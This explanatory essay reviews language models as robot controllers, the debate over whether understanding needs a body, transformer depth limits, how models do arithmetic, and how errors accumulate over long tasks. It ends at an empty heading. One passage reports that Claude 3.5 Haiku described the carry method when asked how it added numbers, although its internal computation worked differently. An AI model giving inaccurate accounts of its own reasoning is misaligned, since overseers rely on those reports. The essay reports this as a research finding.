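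Household work has a longer record. BEHAVIOR is a simulated benchmark of complete chores, such as taking bacon from the refrigerator and cooking it. Cai and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, again with notes from recordings, completed 37.0% at the standard budget, against 14.8% for the best published policy. Stanford HAI's 2026 report put robots' success at household tasks at about 12%. That figure very probably comes from an earlier round of BEHAVIOR. If so, it describes trained policies in simulation around the end of 2025. It predates GPT-6 Astra, and people who quote it as the success rate of real robots in real homes are misreading it.

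Even 37% may overstate how well the model would do housework. BEHAVIOR checks whether a list of conditions holds at some moment. In the bacon task, the model doesn't have to turn the stove off, and burned bacon still counts as cooked. The simulation also pauses while the model computes.

Cai and colleagues built a simulated apartment where time keeps running. GPT-6 Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds later, and by then the egg had charred. In another run, the model opened the refrigerator to put away milk, went off to carry fruit, and left the door open for almost eight minutes. It also kept pushing a tap handle that needed to be turned, until the sink overflowed. These are a few selected failures, reported without a success rate. However, a check of the final state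 would have missed the open refrigerator, because the door was shut by the end.

### Compared with specialised robots

Robots in commercial use mostly avoid the problems that GPT-6 Astra has to solve. A welding arm in a car factory can follow a programmed path because engineers have arranged for every part to arrive in the same place. It needs almost no judgement and works far faster and more accurately than any language model in these tests, but it can't do anything else until someone reprograms it.

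Using language models for flexible robot control is still expensive. The fastest configuration in Robocurve's test costs about $245 an hour in model fees alone, at 54 subtasks an hour and $4.51 per subtask. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost about $5.50 an hour, less than most wages in rich countries, but it would put away only around 14 objects in that time, which a person can do in a minute.

A language model may be more useful for programming a specialised robot than for controlling one. In Zhang and colleagues' piano test, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that moved two simulated robot hands 20 times a second, far faster than the model itself could have issued commands. After 33 tries, the program played a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with an accuracy of 0.90, where 1 means no missing or wrong notes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.89. The program was fairly brittle,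 as its accuracy fell to 0.68 when the tune moved up two semitones. Accuracy on a Chopin excerpt reached only 0.60 after 150 tries.

Aggarwal and Welleck had a frontier model write programs that solved two gift-box tasks using the exact positions of everything in the simulator. They then trained π0.5, which receives only camera images and the robot's own measurements, on the successful runs. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%, and after training it needed no language model to choose its movements.

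## Whether understanding the physical world requires a body

GPT-6 Astra has no body of its own, yet in September 2026 it beat specialised robot policies on a benchmark of tabletop tasks. Whether this counts against the view that AI needs a body depends on why a body is supposed to be necessary. Some people hold that words have no meaning for a system that has never sensed or handled what they refer to. Others hold only that a system can't become skilled at physical tasks without practising them, or just that a body makes learning faster. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, a model might fold a towel well even if the word "towel" meant nothing to it.

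### Words explained by more words

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, rather than only to the people reading them. If someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese, every definition leads to more unknown symbols. On Harnad's view, symbols need grounding, a connection between words and the things, sensations or actions they refer to.

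Grounding doesn't require a system to have sensed everything it can talk about. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, Harnad proposed that a system first forms sensory copies of what it perceives, then reduces them to the features that separate one category from another. The names of these categories make up a basic vocabulary, and the system can build the rest by combining them. In Harnad's example, anyone who can recognize horses and stripes can pick out a zebra from the description "striped horse".

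*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed the objection only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models compute with vectors, so the objection doesn't automatically apply to them. Harnad still thinks they lack grounding. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, he suggests that some of the model's apparent depth comes from constraints inherent in human language at scale.

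The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of the argument against language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across, which are usually about something outside language. M is the set of pairs that match an expression with an intent it can convey. A model trained only on text receives the expressions without the intents, and Bender and Koller argue that it can't learn M from the expressions alone.

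In their story, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the line and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander says a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a couple of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

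Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice, so the story has turned out to be a poor prediction of what text-trained systems can say. A defender can fairly answer that the internet contains plenty of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. But this concedes that enough text can make up for a lot of missing experience, at least in what a model says. Someone can still hold that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, however good its answers are, but that claim then no longer predicts anything about what models can do.

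### Learning by acting and by watching

Yonatan Bisk and colleagues made a more practical case in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020). They sorted the sources a system can learn from into five scopes, from narrowest to widest: a small collection of text, the text of the internet, perception, action in the world, and social interaction. Each scope adds something the narrower ones lack. A film may show someone lifting a box, but a learner who lifts it finds out how heavy it is and can try again with a different grip. Acting also helps separate causes from coincidences, because the learner chooses what to change.

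Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts more weight on prediction. In a conversation at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun said he was no longer very interested in language models and argued for models that learn how the physical world behaves. His case rests partly on a comparison of quantities. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes:

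2,000,000 bytes × 3,600 seconds × 16,000 hours ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A child receives about as much data through vision as there is in all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gains, because most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before.

LeCun doesn't want a model to predict every pixel, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. The model should predict a summary of what comes next. In simplified form, training reduces this error:

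error = ‖P(S(now), action) − S(later)‖

In LeCun's proposed design, one module summarizes a scene as a list of numbers that keeps the predictable parts, and another predicts the later summary from the present one and an action. A robot can then compare the predicted results of possible actions before moving. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun worked on, applied this idea in 2025. It trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then pick up and place objects with robot arms in two labs that had supplied none of its data. Nearly all its training consisted of watching video, so LeCun's position supports the claim that a system needs its own body less than it may seem to.

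### What a system without senses could know

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the strongest reply to the claim about meaning. His paper *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) disputes the premise that a being can think only if it has at some point been able to sense. The idea of a being with no senses or mental images proving that there are infinitely many primes does not seem contradictory. Chalmers argues that such a being is therefore possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. He considers several candidates, including the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. The evidence supports this theory for some human concepts, such as red, but is weak for concepts such as two.

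Language greatly expands what such a being could think about. People today can refer to Aristotle without having met him because a long chain of other speakers connects their use of his name to him. Chalmers argues that a system receiving only text could refer to people and substances in a similar way, because the words it receives are causally linked to the world.

Chalmers also accepts that a being without senses would have limits, mostly in understanding the physical world. It couldn't fully grasp red, pain, walking or how to ride a bicycle, and perhaps not space as people experience it, though it could know their structure, for example that orange lies between red and yellow. He makes a good case that lacking a body doesn't rule out thought, but he leaves open how much of the physical world a bodiless thinker would understand. He doesn't argue that language models actually think.

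Experiments show that text carries much of this structure. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how text-only models arrange color words with how people perceive the colors, and found a significant match, closer for warm colors than for cool ones. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for maps in Llama 2, a text-trained model from Meta. They took the vector h that the network computed for a place name and fitted a simple formula:

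(latitude, longitude) ≈ A·h + b

The values of a and b are the same for every place. For places left out of the fitting, the formula recovered about 90% of the variation in position worldwide, but less than half within New York City. A formula this simple can't contain a map of the world, so most of the information must be in the network. That doesn't show that the model uses this information to answer questions, and representing where cities are doesn't amount to understanding how a cup will tip.

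In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Ellie Pavlick proposes making the dispute testable by comparing the concepts of a text-only model with those of a grounded one. If the concepts don't differ measurably, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to them.

### Comparing word ratings

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words on 18 features with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the features, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings up an image, don't concern a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and five concern movements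 of body parts.

The table shows how closely the OpenAI models' rankings of the words matched people's. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The first row is from the published study, and the others are from its 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
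| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through foot or leg movements | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general features, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six such results on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. When they compared how the words were arranged relative to each other, the OpenAI models were clearly weakest on movement, while Google's were about equally weak on movement and the senses.

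The researchers suggest that either people seldom describe their movements in words or concepts of movement depend more on having a body. The first would be a problem with the data, which better descriptions or recordings could fix. Only the second would support the case for embodiment, and the ratings can't distinguish between them.

GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved most over the text-only models GPT-3.5 and PaLM on features that people's ratings link to sight. This link accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26% in Gemini's. Their results for touch improved along with those for sight, which suggests that training on one sense can partly make up for the lack of another.

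Images can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and it also improved on taste, which had almost no link to sight in the human data. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was 0.05 below. DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4 in an additional test.

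The ratings also measure knowledge of what people report, which is narrower than understanding. When the researchers asked how much the models experienced a word through the senses, they got replies that the models had no body. The researchers then asked how much human beings experience it. The OpenAI ratings date from mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about models in December 2026.

A small amount of extra training can close much of the gap without a body. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, which accepts images but whose ratings for sight were initially unrelated to people's (−0.08). Training it on human ratings raised the similarity between its arrangement of the test words and people's from 0.19 to 0.72. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses even improved its English ratings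 of movement. But training in a question-and-answer format improved the ratings much less, so the model may partly have learned how to fill in this kind of questionnaire.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) gave 21 models a more open-ended task: listing properties of abstract concepts. Their lists differed consistently and widely from people's, but the difference was smaller when the models gave ratings. Models seem to contain more information about bodily experience than their unprompted answers show.

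### What the robot results can settle

The robot tests of 2026 are mainly evidence about physical skill. GPT-6 Astra led on RoboDojo without demonstrations, so a model can reach some competence with a robot arm without practising those tasks. Kai Williams writes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) that people tried the model on robots because of its skill at 3D modeling on a computer. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap arm and some brushes, and after five iterations it painted an impressive picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

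Practice still seems to matter for finer skills. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports that the model struggled to coordinate the contacts between a robotic hand's fingers and an object, a skill people rarely put into words. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that studying recordings of another robot's successful attempts raised the model's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% on SIMPLE, a set of humanoid tasks. Without demonstrations, the model had trouble working out how unfamiliar mechanisms worked.

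How much we can conclude from the early success depends on GPT-6 Astra's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists over 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video, with the audio and video represented partly through transcripts or captions. Unlike the octopus, the model had more than text to learn from, so its results are weak evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

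The summary doesn't mention robot data or rule it out. OpenAI left the box for other kinds of data unticked, but a robot recording is mostly video, and joint angles can be stored as text, so robot data could be counted under those categories. The company also used private third-party datasets and vendor-made material, which it describes only in general terms.

There are reasons to suspect that GPT-6 Astra was trained on some robot data. *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* (Urwin, 2025) described a revived robotics effort that could supply data for the company's models. Gizchina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret* reported that about 100 people were collecting robot-arm data for OpenAI. In November 2026, the company dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers to other divisions, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes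 researchers* (2026). None of this shows that the data was used to train GPT-6 Astra.

If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a private collection of recorded movements, the model's success would still count against the claim that a system must practise with its own body, but not against the weaker claim that physical skill has to come from some body's recorded movements. Models from Anthropic and Google did about as well as GPT-6 Astra or better in later tests on physical robots. This makes a private collection at OpenAI less likely to be the main explanation, though all three companies could have used such data.

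The robot results provide almost no evidence about whether a body makes learning more efficient, because they test a finished model. The training figures are more useful. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 57,000 years to read ten trillion tokens, which is about 7.5 trillion words. Children learn to speak and to handle objects from far less language. That fits the idea that a body speeds up learning, but children also start with a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody has trained the same model with and without a body to see how much data a body saves.

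The robot results can't settle the claim about meaning. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad distinguishes a Turing test of conversation from a harder one, in which a machine must also match what people can do with their bodies and its words must be grounded in those abilities. GPT-6 Astra is far from passing the harder test. Even if a later model passed it, someone who thinks meaning requires felt experience could still deny that the model understood the word "towel", however reliably it folded towels.

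## Why exact calculation fails over many steps

For years, language models were worse than a pocket calculator at adding up a column of figures. One reason is that the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which is too little for some calculations, so the model has to write down intermediate results. The other reason is that each written step can go wrong, and a tiny risk per step becomes a large one over hundreds of steps.

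### What fits into one prediction

Almost all frontier models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. Smaller models have about 32 layers and larger ones 80 or more. The layers run one after another, but each layer updates all the tokens at the same time. A longer question therefore adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the network gets no more sequential steps in which one result can build on another.

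That is enough for many problems. To find out whether a light is on after 1,000 flips of a switch, the network only has to count the flips and check whether the number is even, because the order of the flips doesn't matter.

The order of swaps matters when someone shuffles a row of objects. Starting from A B C D E, swapping the first and third gives C B A D E, and swapping the third and fifth then gives C B E D A, with A at the end. The same two swaps in the opposite order give E B A D C, with A in the middle. Most people would keep track by writing down the row after every swap, which a transformer can't do if it has to answer immediately.

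This difficulty first appears with five objects. Mathematicians can break any shuffle of four or fewer objects into a few stages that each work like counting. No such breakdown exists for five or more, which is also why there is no general formula for equations of the fifth degree.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the same problem can occur in ordinary tasks, such as following a chess game from the start and end squares of each move, or remembering who holds which coin after a series of trades. Tracking five objects is a good test case because, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other tracking task in this family can be converted into it.

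In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn to follow such shuffles. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running summary, learned to follow them with one layer. But recurrent networks are slower to train because they can't process a whole text at once. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) suggests that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

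### With and without written steps

In the same paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that a shallow circuit can solve. They later proved, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), that writing out enough intermediate steps lifts this limit.

The formal version uses two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input's length, and each gate can check whether at least k of its inputs are on. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The first theorem is:

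problems a transformer can solve in one pass ⊆ TC⁰

Tracking five objects through a sequence of shuffles is among the hardest problems in the complexity class NC¹. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that NC¹ is larger than the class TC⁰. If it is, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through sequences of every length.

For the second theorem, let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve when it writes t(n) intermediate tokens for an input of length n. Then:

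TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME is the set of problems that an idealized computer can solve within the given number of steps, and SPACE is the set it can solve with the given amount of memory. The left side means that a transformer can imitate each step of such a computer by writing one token. The right side limits what the extra tokens can achieve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) add in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a logarithmic number of written steps is too few to track shuffles.

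| Steps written for n swaps | Steps if n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve | Tracks five objects at any length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most the problems in TC⁰ | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About log n | 10 | At most the problems that need very little memory | No, under standard conjectures |
| About n | 1,000 | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do | Yes |
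| About a power of n | 1,000,000 if the power is 2 | With all powers allowed, exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Yes |

With about n steps, the model uses the same method people do, writing the new row after each swap so that each update is a simple lookup.

### What the theorems leave open

The negative theorem applies only to inputs above a certain length, which may be longer than anyone needs. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can combine the first swap with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and then combine the results in pairs again. Ten rounds of this handle 1,000 swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for problems of this type up to a length of 107, and 80 layers for lengths up to about 440,000.

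The theorem also concerns exact solutions, so it doesn't by itself rule out a transformer that is right most of the time. It assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, but higher precision probably wouldn't avoid the limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

The positive theorem proves only that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealized transformer. Training may not find those weights, as with next-token prediction in general.

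*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps trained networks can follow in one pass, using a version of the five-object problem with 60 possible arrangements, where a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. Small transformers with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 steps. The 8-layer network handled as many steps as the proof guarantees for 32 layers. But the number of steps grew roughly with the square of the number of layers, whereas it would grow exponentially if the networks combined swaps in pairs. This is weak evidence that they had learned some other method, since only three sizes were compared.

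The limit disappeared when networks wrote out the new arrangement after every step. They were then right every time at every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

Networks that skipped some of the arrangements did no better than guessing, probably because training didn't teach them to combine several steps at once. The theorems don't explain the failure, because a network that writes every second arrangement still writes more as the input grows, and a 4-layer network can follow about 30 steps without writing anything.

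He and colleagues then described the problem in words to Qwen3 models, a family of open models from 2025 with up to 32 billion weights. Without a reasoning trace, none got more than 3% right, even with only four steps. With its full trace, the largest got 62% right at four steps and 29% at eight. Four steps are well within what a network of that depth could do, so the theorem can't explain the failure. When chatbots get such short calculations wrong, the cause is more likely to be what the model learned, although people sometimes cite these proofs as the explanation.

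The content of a trace also matters in ordinary mathematics. On school competition problems and the MATH-500 set, replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a finished trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the models could still find the sentence that contained the answer.

### How a model adds two numbers

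Models can do some arithmetic without writing anything down. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how three mid-sized open models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a by a combination of its size and its position on several dials:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A dial with T = 10 has ten marks, so it records a number's last digit. On this dial, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Turning by both amounts leads to 15, which is the same mark as 5, so the sum ends in 5. The network can combine two positions because of a standard formula for adding angles:

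cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

In GPT-J, the model the researchers studied most closely, layers 9 to 14 copy both numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 combine them, and later layers turn the result into an answer. To check that GPT-J uses the dials, the researchers erased that part of its vectors, which harmed its addition about as much as erasing the vectors completely. But the method isn't exact in practice. GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right, and Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models, got 98.0%.

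Anthropic's researchers report a similar division of labor in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another looks up that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's account of its own calculation is therefore poor evidence of how the calculation works.

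The model also uses the lookup for 6 plus 9 outside arithmetic problems. When it completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced that lookup with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

These shortcuts don't extend well to longer numbers. When a sum ends in 5, an estimate of 92 is close enough to pick 95 over 85 or 105. For two ten-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be within 5 of the true sum, which requires accuracy of about one part in a billion. The model can't memorize all the answers either, because there are about 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, compared with 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. It has to split long numbers into pieces and carry digits from one piece to the next, and it presumably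 sees far fewer long sums than short ones in training.

Circuits of fixed depth can add and multiply whole numbers of any length, so both operations are in TC⁰. The theorems about depth therefore don't rule out a transformer doing either in one pass.

### Why multiplication is harder to learn

Multiplication became a standard example of what language models couldn't do. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues represented multiplication and other problems as graphs of dependent steps. GPT-4 did worse as the graphs got deeper, according to Merrill and Sabharwal's summary. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which GPT-4 and one of Meta's larger Llama 3.2 models still failed to multiply two four-digit numbers.

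Bai and colleagues looked for the cause in a very small transformer. If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them, and so on, then each digit c of the product comes from:

sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k

cₖ = the last digit of (sₖ + the carry from position k − 1)

The last digit of the product depends on one multiplication, a₀ × b₀. The fourth digit from the end depends directly on four multiplications and, through the carries, on six others. The middle digits are the hardest because the network has to combine information from all over both numbers.

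A network trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications completely right. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the third from the end, but it never learned the four in between. Another network of the same size, with just two layers, reached 100%. Its training examples included the written steps at first, and the researchers then removed a few steps at a time until only the question and the answer were left. Its first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collects the ones it needs.

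The network that failed was evidently large enough to multiply, so the fault was in how it learned. Bai and colleagues also say that a larger network doesn't help, because one with 12 layers still scored below 1%. But they mention another team's model with two billion weights that reached 95%, which looks like a considerable improvement, though its training may also have differed.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line. If the products of the digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 weights can learn to multiply. But a language model receives numbers in a line, so it would first have to lay out the grid itself.

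A model with a reasoning trace can multiply by writing out the partial products, as a schoolchild would. It is hard to judge from a chat window how well this works because, as Bai and colleagues note, a commercial model that multiplies correctly may be using a tool. Tests that bar tools are better evidence. On one such test, Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning effort was enough for Gemini 4 Carbon to get nearly all the mathematical and algorithmic questions right. But those questions are short, and a model that gets nearly all short calculations right can still fail at long ones.

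### How small errors add up

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The chance of completing H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times. To find the horizon length at a chosen success rate s, set this equal to s and take logarithms:

pᴴ = s

H · ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has about an even chance of completing 693. But someone who needs to be 99% sure of the result can trust the second model with only about 10 steps.

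| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the number of steps a model can complete with 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. As Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a model that improves from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% doubles the length of the task it can complete each time, even though its gains on a test of single steps get smaller.

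The formula makes three assumptions that are not quite true: that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

Average step accuracy can mislead when errors cluster. A model that performs 999 steps perfectly and always fails the thousandth has a step accuracy of 99.9%. The formula gives it a 37% chance of completing all 1,000 steps, but it never will. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a puzzle with a long series of moves. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made most of their errors on a few hard steps, where they failed more than half the time. A correct first move also made the following ones more reliable, so the errors weren't independent.

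Self-correction works in the model's favor. If the model catches and repairs a share q of its errors, its step accuracy in effect becomes:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a model with 99% accuracy per step checks its own work and repairs nine out of ten errors, it performs like one with 99.9% accuracy. The longest task it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693.

### The running-sum test

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge, to measure horizon length directly. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one or more of the words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total falls to −39.

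The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models with one word per turn and no reasoning trace. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. By the horizon formula, that corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step.

Larger models lasted for more turns than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge. Models looked up values and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they didn't have to keep a running total. The errors came mainly from having to look up a number and update the total at the same time.

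Accuracy also declined from turn to turn. This could have been because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two possible causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers had wrong totals, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

The researchers scored only the latest update, so a planted error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. If the conversation gave the total after "alarm" and "coach" as 70 instead of 57, the right answer after "doubt" and "cable" was −26.

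When the earlier turns contained no errors, the smaller models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But the more errors Sinha and colleagues planted in those turns, the worse all of these models did, including the largest. They call this effect self-conditioning.

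One proposed explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. If that is right, getting better at predicting text won't fix the problem, which fits the finding that larger models had it too.

Self-conditioning may also affect more realistic work. The researchers reviewed AI agents' failed attempts at three tests and estimated how many followed a similar pattern, in which the agent repeated or built on its earlier mistakes. The share was 48% for household tasks in a text-based simulation, 33% for online shopping and 20% for general research questions. These figures depend on the researchers' own reading of each attempt, so they are much less reliable than the planted-error results.

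### What reasoning traces change

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they wrote a reasoning trace before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One plausible reason is that training with rewards for correct answers weakens the tendency to continue a text in the same manner. Another is that the software deletes the traces of earlier turns, so the model works out each answer afresh. The researchers also saw that the model didn't refer back to its previous answers.

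Asking an ordinary model to work step by step did not have this effect. Asking models to check their totals before continuing gave mixed results. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled their context windows, and they then failed sooner. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked better, but this suits only tasks where the latest result contains everything needed for the next step.

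Traces also let a model do much more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a trace, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. The next table shows the results for models with traces. Its last column is calculated from the horizon formula and assumes that errors are evenly spread and stay uncorrected.

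| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

GPT-5 completed five times as many steps as the next model. Its accuracy per step was about 99.99%, compared with 99.95% for the next model, a difference that an ordinary test with a few hundred questions would not detect. Because of the cost, the researchers tried only 20 to 50 lists per model, so the numbers are rough, but the gap is probably too large to be chance.

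These models are more than a year old, so their scores are best treated as a minimum for what frontier models could do in December 2026. Even GPT-5's error rate would be a problem in bookkeeping. A firm that used it to add up 10,000 entries a day would get about one error a day, while a spreadsheet would make none.

Some long calculations are harder than a sum. The order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter, so a future model could in theory learn to add the whole list in one pass. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test by having models multiply a chain of two-by-two matrices (tables of numbers), where order matters, as it does with the shuffled row. Without a trace, none of the models could multiply even two matrices, which takes eight multiplications and four additions. With a trace, they could multiply considerably longer chains.

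## Long puzzles and the dispute over what they show

Solving a puzzle requires choosing the steps as well as carrying them out, unlike keeping a running sum, where every step is the same. A wrong answer can therefore come from a bad plan or from mistakes in carrying out a good one. In June 2025, researchers at Apple used four puzzles to argue that models with reasoning traces run into a fundamental limit. Most of the debate that followed was about whether the models had failed at planning or at execution.

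### Two puzzles of known length

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to rebuild the stack on the third peg. To free the largest disk, the player first moves the n − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. After moving the largest disk, the player moves the other n − 1 disks again to put them on top of it:

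moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and twenty take 1,048,575.

Checkers Jumping uses a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump into it over one checker of the other color, and the two colors have to change sides. Every red checker must pass every blue one, which takes n² jumps. Each of the 2n checkers travels n + 1 cells, so together they cover 2n(n + 1) cells. The jumps account for 2n² of these, which leaves 2n slides:

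moves(n) = n² + 2n = (n + 1)² − 1

Checkers Jumping takes 195 moves with 13 checkers of each color. The number of moves grows much more slowly than in the Tower of Hanoi as pieces are added. But checkers can't move backward, so a legal move can block the row for good, whereas any move in the Tower of Hanoi can be reversed.

### The collapse

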